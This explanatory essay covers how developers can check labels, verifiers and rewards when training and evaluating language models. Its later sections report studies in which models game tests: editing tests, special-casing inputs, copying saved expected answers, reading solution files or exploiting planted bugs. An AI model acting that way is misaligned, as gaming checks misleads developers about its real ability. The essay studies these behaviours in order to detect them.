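An expert who can't give the right answer may be able to rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist, for example, might be unable to diagnose a patient but certain the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments.

Take questions with K possible answers, and suppose an expert has ruled out one wrong answer to each, chosen at random from all the wrong ones. If the model is right, it never picks the ruled-out answer. If it is wrong, it picks that answer with probability 1/(K − 1). Let A be the model's accuracy and q the share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out answer. Then

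1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1), so A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

On questions with four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 70%. The researchers randomize which option is checked by sending each question to a randomly chosen specialist, who is responsible for one option and says whether it is the answer. If the specialist says yes, the question is treated as an ordinary one with a known answer.

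These partial answers are less informative than full ones, so the developer needs more of them. Matching the precision of n full answers takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) partial ones. For a model that is 80% accurate (A = 0.8) on four-option questions (K = 4), 1,050 partial answers give the same precision as 300 full ones.

The method doesn't help directly with judging whether a proof step is valid, because there are only two possible answers and ruling out one establishes the other. A developer could instead ask which of four steps in a proof contains the mistake, and have specialists confirm the steps they understand are correct. As with full answers, the estimate fails if the specialist on limits misses the same mistakes as the labeller.

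### Answers that arrive later

Some questions are hard to answer now but will be easy to check later. An election forecast is uncertain until the votes are counted. A conjecture may go unproved for years, and a disputed proof step may become certain once somebody writes it out for a proof checker. The labeller labels these questions before the outcome is known, so the outcome can later show where the labeller was wrong on hard questions.

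Suppose the developer records the model's verdicts on 200 hard proof steps today, and people settle 50 of those steps over the next year. If the 50 are a fair sample, about ten of them exchange two limits, and a model that imitates the labeller misjudges all ten. If models also make ordinary mistakes on a tenth of hard steps, the imitator fails about 14 of the 50 and a truthful model about 5. These 50 answers are more useful than any number of easy ones, though the steps settled first may be the easier ones, in which case the test would miss some of the errors.

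Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, say the gold standard for testing forecasts is to wait for open questions to resolve. But that can take months or years, and developers usually want test results before they release a model, so they often use resolved questions whose outcomes became known after the model's training data end. Bowkis and colleagues suggest doing the same with completed research projects.

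The answers can leak in several ways. When a test includes only settled questions, the fact that a question is settled can reveal its answer. For example, a test in 2025 might include the question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model that knew the date of the test could deduce that the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting set, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers this way. In a set generated from news stories, even weak classifiers scored over 80% by picking up on how the questions were written.

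Search tools also leak later information. When the researchers limited a search for "wuhan" to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic. The training cutoffs that companies give for their models aren't reliable either. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that November. When the prompt said its cutoff was November, it gave the right date, although Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this might have been a guess based on earlier news.

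They recommend using only questions whose answers could be checked by the time of the test, whichever way they turned out, and leaving a few months between the model's stated training cutoff and the first outcome. The model's release date is a safer boundary, because the released weights can't contain anything that happened afterwards. A leak does more harm here than in an ordinary test, because a model with the outcome in its training data can give the right answer from memory and still follow the labeller on every hard question that remains open.

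Delayed outcomes are also rarely independent. Dozens of forecasts may depend on who wins one election, and a model that happens to predict the winner will look accurate on all of them. The same problem arises with 50 proof steps if one new theorem settled most of them.

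## Do known-outcome examples work when the training signal is a reward?

Yes, but improvement on them is weaker evidence that the training signal was correct than it is in supervised training. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores the model's answers, and mistakes in those scores are the equivalent of wrong labels. Developers can use known-outcome problems to check the scoring as well as the model. If the model gets worse at these problems, something has gone wrong, but the rewards may still have been wrong if it gets better, because some models improve even when their rewards are random. Developers can also use tasks that have no honest solution and treat a pass as a warning sign.

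### From labels to rewards

A label gives the model the right answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. The verifier, which is the program or model that decides whether an answer earns reward, typically compares the answer with a reference or runs tests on a piece of code, then gives it 1 or 0. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), takes several answers to the same problem and calculates an advantage for each:

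advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two answers out of eight pass, those two each have an advantage of +1.73 and the other six each have −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

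A verifier can pass a wrong answer or fail a right one, and both mistakes are injected errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of them. If the mistakes are random, a right answer earns reward with probability 1 minus the false-failure rate, and a wrong answer earns it at the false-pass rate. The difference is what the model can learn from:

signal = 1 − false-pass rate − false-failure rate

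A checker's signal is the share of right answers it passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. In theory, the model learns at a speed proportional to the signal if it is positive, drifts if it is zero, and learns to answer wrongly if it is negative. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one rule-based checker failed 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones, so its signal was 0.90. A language model used as a verifier failed 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones, so its signal was 0.50.

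Training on rewards can also make an absorbed error more extreme than training on labels does. Suppose the developer of the proof-judging model rewards it for matching the untrusted labeller's verdicts. In the category where the labeller is wrong 60% of the time, the signal is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6, or −0.2. A model trained on those labels would give the wrong verdict a probability of 60%. But a model that gives the wrong verdict 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.52, while one that always gives it gets 0.60, so training on rewards keeps pushing the model towards the wrong verdict. If the labeller were wrong 40% of the time, it would push the model towards the right verdict instead. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which stops the push partway.

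### Errors the model can exploit

The error rate alone poorly predicts the damage to training. In a study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, versus 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30%.

A false pass does much more harm if the model can learn to cause it. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that also passed wrong answers if they contained a particular feature, such as a certain word. Accuracy ended at 85.6% with a correct verifier, but at 0.6% when one such word earned a false pass. It stalled at 64.3% with another word. When a feature earned a false pass only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

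Other false passes are nearly harmless because the model can't produce more of them. In a 2026 experiment by Zhang, code tests that let some wrong programs through raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2. A developer who knows only that a verifier passes 5% of wrong answers can't tell which outcome to expect.

### Testing the verifier

A developer can test a verifier by giving it answers already known to be right or wrong. The right answers should come in many forms, since rule-based checkers often reject an unfamiliar format. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct rewrites. One checker also had a bug that a test set of small numbers would not have exposed, because it accepted off-by-one answers only when the reference was 10,000 or larger.

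The earlier sampling formula applies here too, so a verifier that passes 1% of wrong answers takes about 300 of them to catch.

The test should cover the whole scoring system, including how it handles an unusable answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model graded code from 1 to 5 and another rewrote the grader's instructions to bring its grades closer to reference scores. The second model once replaced the entire grading guide with a placeholder. The grader's replies became unreadable, and the scoring program silently recorded a 3 for each one. These 3s happened to be closer to the reference scores than the grader's real grades had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the placeholder as the best guide. A developer who had first tested the scoring program with a blank reply, which should receive no valid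 grade, would have found the fault.

Testing the verifier once, before training, isn't enough, because the model's answers change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with a verifier that had no reference answers. It rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. It also rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, so testing it only on easy problems with known answers would have made it look almost perfect. The survey recommends measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

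### Testing the model

Known-outcome problems used to test the model itself should stay out of training, for the same reason as in supervised training. They also need a different grader from the verifier that supplied the rewards. If the model has learned to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts, the verifier will accept its wrong answers to these problems too.

Wahi saw this problem in a system that optimised a model's instructions instead of its weights. The optimiser added vocabulary that the grading model scored highly, and the pass rate for the explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the system had become no better at identifying faults in contracts.

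Comparing results problem by problem can also reveal losses that don't show up in average accuracy. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, three models trained with rewards based on their own majority answers lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%. Their average accuracy still stayed level or rose, presumably because they became more consistent on the problems they could already solve.

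Adding trusted rewards to training doesn't reliably remove a learned exploit. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using it every tenth step turned a permanent stall into a delay, but they had to use it every second step to prevent collapse. Even then, the model kept producing the feature that had earned false passes.

### Why random rewards can raise accuracy

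Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about which answers are right. Shao and colleagues nevertheless found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent competition.

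Shao and colleagues suspect that the cause is clipping, which in GRPO limits how much a single update can change each word's probability, in proportion to its current value. With a 20% limit, a word with a probability of 10% can rise only to 12%, but a word at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Random updates could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in a style resembling computer code, which works well on these problems.

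*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. It argues that clipping mainly affects how varied the model's answers are, and that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains. It attributes the gains to the model's existing ability, since a model that is usually right gives few wrong answers that rewards assigned by coin toss could reinforce. It also reports gains in models outside the Qwen-Math family.

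Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often they completed the rest word for word:

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
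| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Qwen model also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each question. Wu and colleagues then trained it on freshly generated arithmetic. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Wu and colleagues concluded that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

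They also found a more mundane cause. The model's starting score was artificially low because the test used a chat format it had not been trained on. Much of the apparent gain only restored the accuracy the model already had without that format.

Memorised test problems can't be the whole explanation, though. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, saw large gains on mathematics problems they had generated themselves. They used two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general training and one from soon after it began training on more selective, task-focused data. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers, and the researchers assigned random rewards to both sets. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, 16 times per combination:

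| Source of the answers | Checkpoint they trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each set, both checkpoints received identical answers and rewards, so the number of wrong answers that happened to earn reward can't explain why the later checkpoint gained more. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy always stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They conclude that random rewards can bring out an ability the model already has, provided the prompt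 points towards it.

This effect is less dependable than the best runs suggest. When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's answers, its best run reached 80.0%, but the average gain was 4.5 points. This may be why Wu and colleagues saw only instability. Identifying the best run also requires known answers, so a developer who selected one this way would supply the information that the rewards lacked. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains an open question, because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping.

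### What rising accuracy says about the reward

On MATH-500, correct rewards raised accuracy by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. Whatever the cause, this makes a 20-point gain weak evidence that a verifier works.

A model's overall accuracy can even improve while it learns an error. Suppose the proof-judging model initially misjudges 30 of the 300 known-outcome examples. Reinforcement learning reduces its ordinary mistakes to 9 but teaches it to misjudge all 12 exchanges of limits. It now gets 21 wrong, so its accuracy has risen from 90% to 93%.

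The most useful control in this setting is therefore an identical run with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi recommend this, along with a run that rewards only the format of the answer. They also suggest testing more than one family of models and using problems newer than the model. Older problems aren't always contaminated, since the Qwen model could complete almost none of Minerva Math, which dates from 2022. But a developer who uses old problems should at least check whether the model can finish them from a fragment.

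### Tasks with no honest solution

A task's known outcome can also be failure, as with the canaries whose reference answer is deliberately wrong. Wahi discovered their value by accident in a set of 47 contract-analysis cases. The reference answer to one case wrongly required the system to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Several runs still scored 47 out of 47, because the systems had found saved results from earlier tests and copied the expected answers. When Wahi removed their access to files, the score fell to 32 out of 47 (68.1%).

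In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) create such tasks on purpose. They take programming tasks from two established benchmarks and change the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong result. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results from the same input. The researchers tell the model in the prompt to follow the written instructions, to stop if a test is wrong, and not to modify the tests. The model can therefore pass only by violating the instructions, so they count every pass as cheating.

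They used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests. For the 349 SWE-bench tasks, which involve repairing real software, they then checked that both the original correct solution and an empty one failed the altered tests. This check removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They couldn't do it for the 103 shorter LiveCodeBench tasks, which have no standard solutions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks and o3 passed 49%. Some models edited the tests despite the instruction, and others wrote code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

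These rates depend heavily on the conditions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with a loosely worded prompt to 1% with the strictest. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, an option to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but made the models worse at the original tasks. A developer comparing checkpoints should therefore keep the prompt and permissions the same for each one.

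Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, use tasks that have an honest solution but also contain a planted shortcut. They took 21 text games and gave the models access to a simulated file system containing, depending on the game, the solution, source code with a bug, or the opponent's private instructions, which the model could read or alter. A program records whether the model uses the shortcut, so nobody has to judge its behaviour from a transcript.

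Twelve models used a shortcut in 17.2% of runs on average, where a run was three games in a row. The averages for individual models ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast:

| Planted shortcut | Average rate of use |
|---|---|
| Bug in the game's code | 34.8% |
| Opponent's instructions, readable | 17.5% |
| File containing the solution | 12.7% |
| Opponent's instructions, editable | 3.8% |

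Differences between individual models are less certain because each model had only 25 runs with a planted bug. Rates of 28% and 40% correspond to 7 and 10 runs.

In separate experiments, five models generally used shortcuts more in harder games. Zhong and colleagues found the reverse in SWE-bench, where models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. They suggest that even a shortcut can require a good understanding of a complicated program. In the games, models used shortcuts less when explicitly forbidden to, but didn't stop entirely. Once a model had used a shortcut in one game, it almost always did so again in later games of the same run.

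### False alarms and exploits that avoid the test

A pass on an impossible task is a reason to investigate but, as Wahi cautions, not proof of cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests in ImpossibleBench, a few solutions still passed, and most of these seemed to be written generally enough to accommodate unexpected tests. These passes appear to be false alarms, because the model couldn't have tailored its code to tests it couldn't see.

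The planted shortcuts have a similar weakness. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weak model may trigger a bug without realising it. Their prompts didn't forbid reading other files. But they have evidence that some uses were deliberate, including repeated use and written reasoning in which models acknowledged the rules before breaking them.

A clean result doesn't prove honesty either, because a model can cheat on other tasks but not on the test cases. Wahi hasn't observed a system that deliberately failed an impossible case while cheating on the others, but doesn't rule it out. A model might also learn to report contradictory tests, as the strict prompts request, and still take shortcuts where nothing looks suspicious. Tasks with planted shortcuts can catch some of this cheating because they can also be solved honestly.

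Wahi recommends measuring how often impossible cases miss real exploits and how often they raise false alarms, and deciding in advance how to respond if a system passes one. Results from these cases should also stay out of the main quality score, since a system that behaves correctly will fail them.

It is even more important to keep known-outcome examples out of the rewards. If eight honest attempts at an impossible task all fail, every advantage is zero and the attempts don't change the model. But if one attempt cheats and passes, the GRPO formula gives it an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. A few impossible tasks meant to detect cheating could therefore teach the model to cheat if they were included in the training set.

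### Choosing which problems get a true label

A developer who doesn't have a true answer for every training problem can use the model's own majority answer as the label. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that models trained this way improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly, as training reinforced wrong majority answers. Training remained stable when they excluded problems with a wrong majority answer.

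They then asked which problems should get a true label if the developer can pay for only 20%. Their measure is the distance between two lists of advantages for the same group of answers, one calculated with the true label and the other with the majority answer:

value of a true label = √(sum of squared differences between the two advantages of each answer)

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times, giving 12 four times, 15 three times and 9 once. If 15 is correct, a true label reverses the direction of training for seven of the eight answers, and the label's value is 5.33. If all eight answers are wrong, the label only stops the model from being rewarded for 12, and its value is 2.83. If 12 is correct, the label changes nothing, so its value is zero.

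Calculating this value requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues train two small classifiers to estimate it from the model's answers and internal activity. One predicts whether the majority answer is right, and the other predicts how many of the minority answers are right on doubtful problems. The method keeps the majority labels that look reliable, obtains true labels for the most valuable doubtful problems, and drops the rest.

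They tested it on three sizes of Qwen3 model. The figures are average accuracies on six sets of mathematics problems:

| Labels used in training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True labels for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| True labels for a chosen 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
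| True labels for all problems | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Deliberately choosing which problems received true labels scored 2.8, 4.9 and 8.1 points higher than choosing them at random. Providing true labels for a random 20% of problems was hardly better than providing none.

Some of that advantage came from dropping doubtful problems, since the random method kept every remaining majority label, right or wrong. Wang and colleagues also tested an ideal way of choosing, which used the exact value of each label but kept the other majority labels. It scored 22.8%, 35.0% and 39.5%, so with the smallest model even ideal choice did no better than random choice. Random choice also improved when they trained on only the problems with true labels. The choice still helped somewhat, because their method did worse when they replaced its second classifier with random selection.

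This way of choosing problems suits training but would be a poor way to choose known-outcome examples. If the model gives the same wrong answer all eight times, every advantage is zero with either label. A true label then has no value for training, because training can't reinforce a right answer that the model never gives. But a model that has fully learned an error would give the same wrong answer every time, and a developer would need known-outcome examples chosen at random or by category to find that error.
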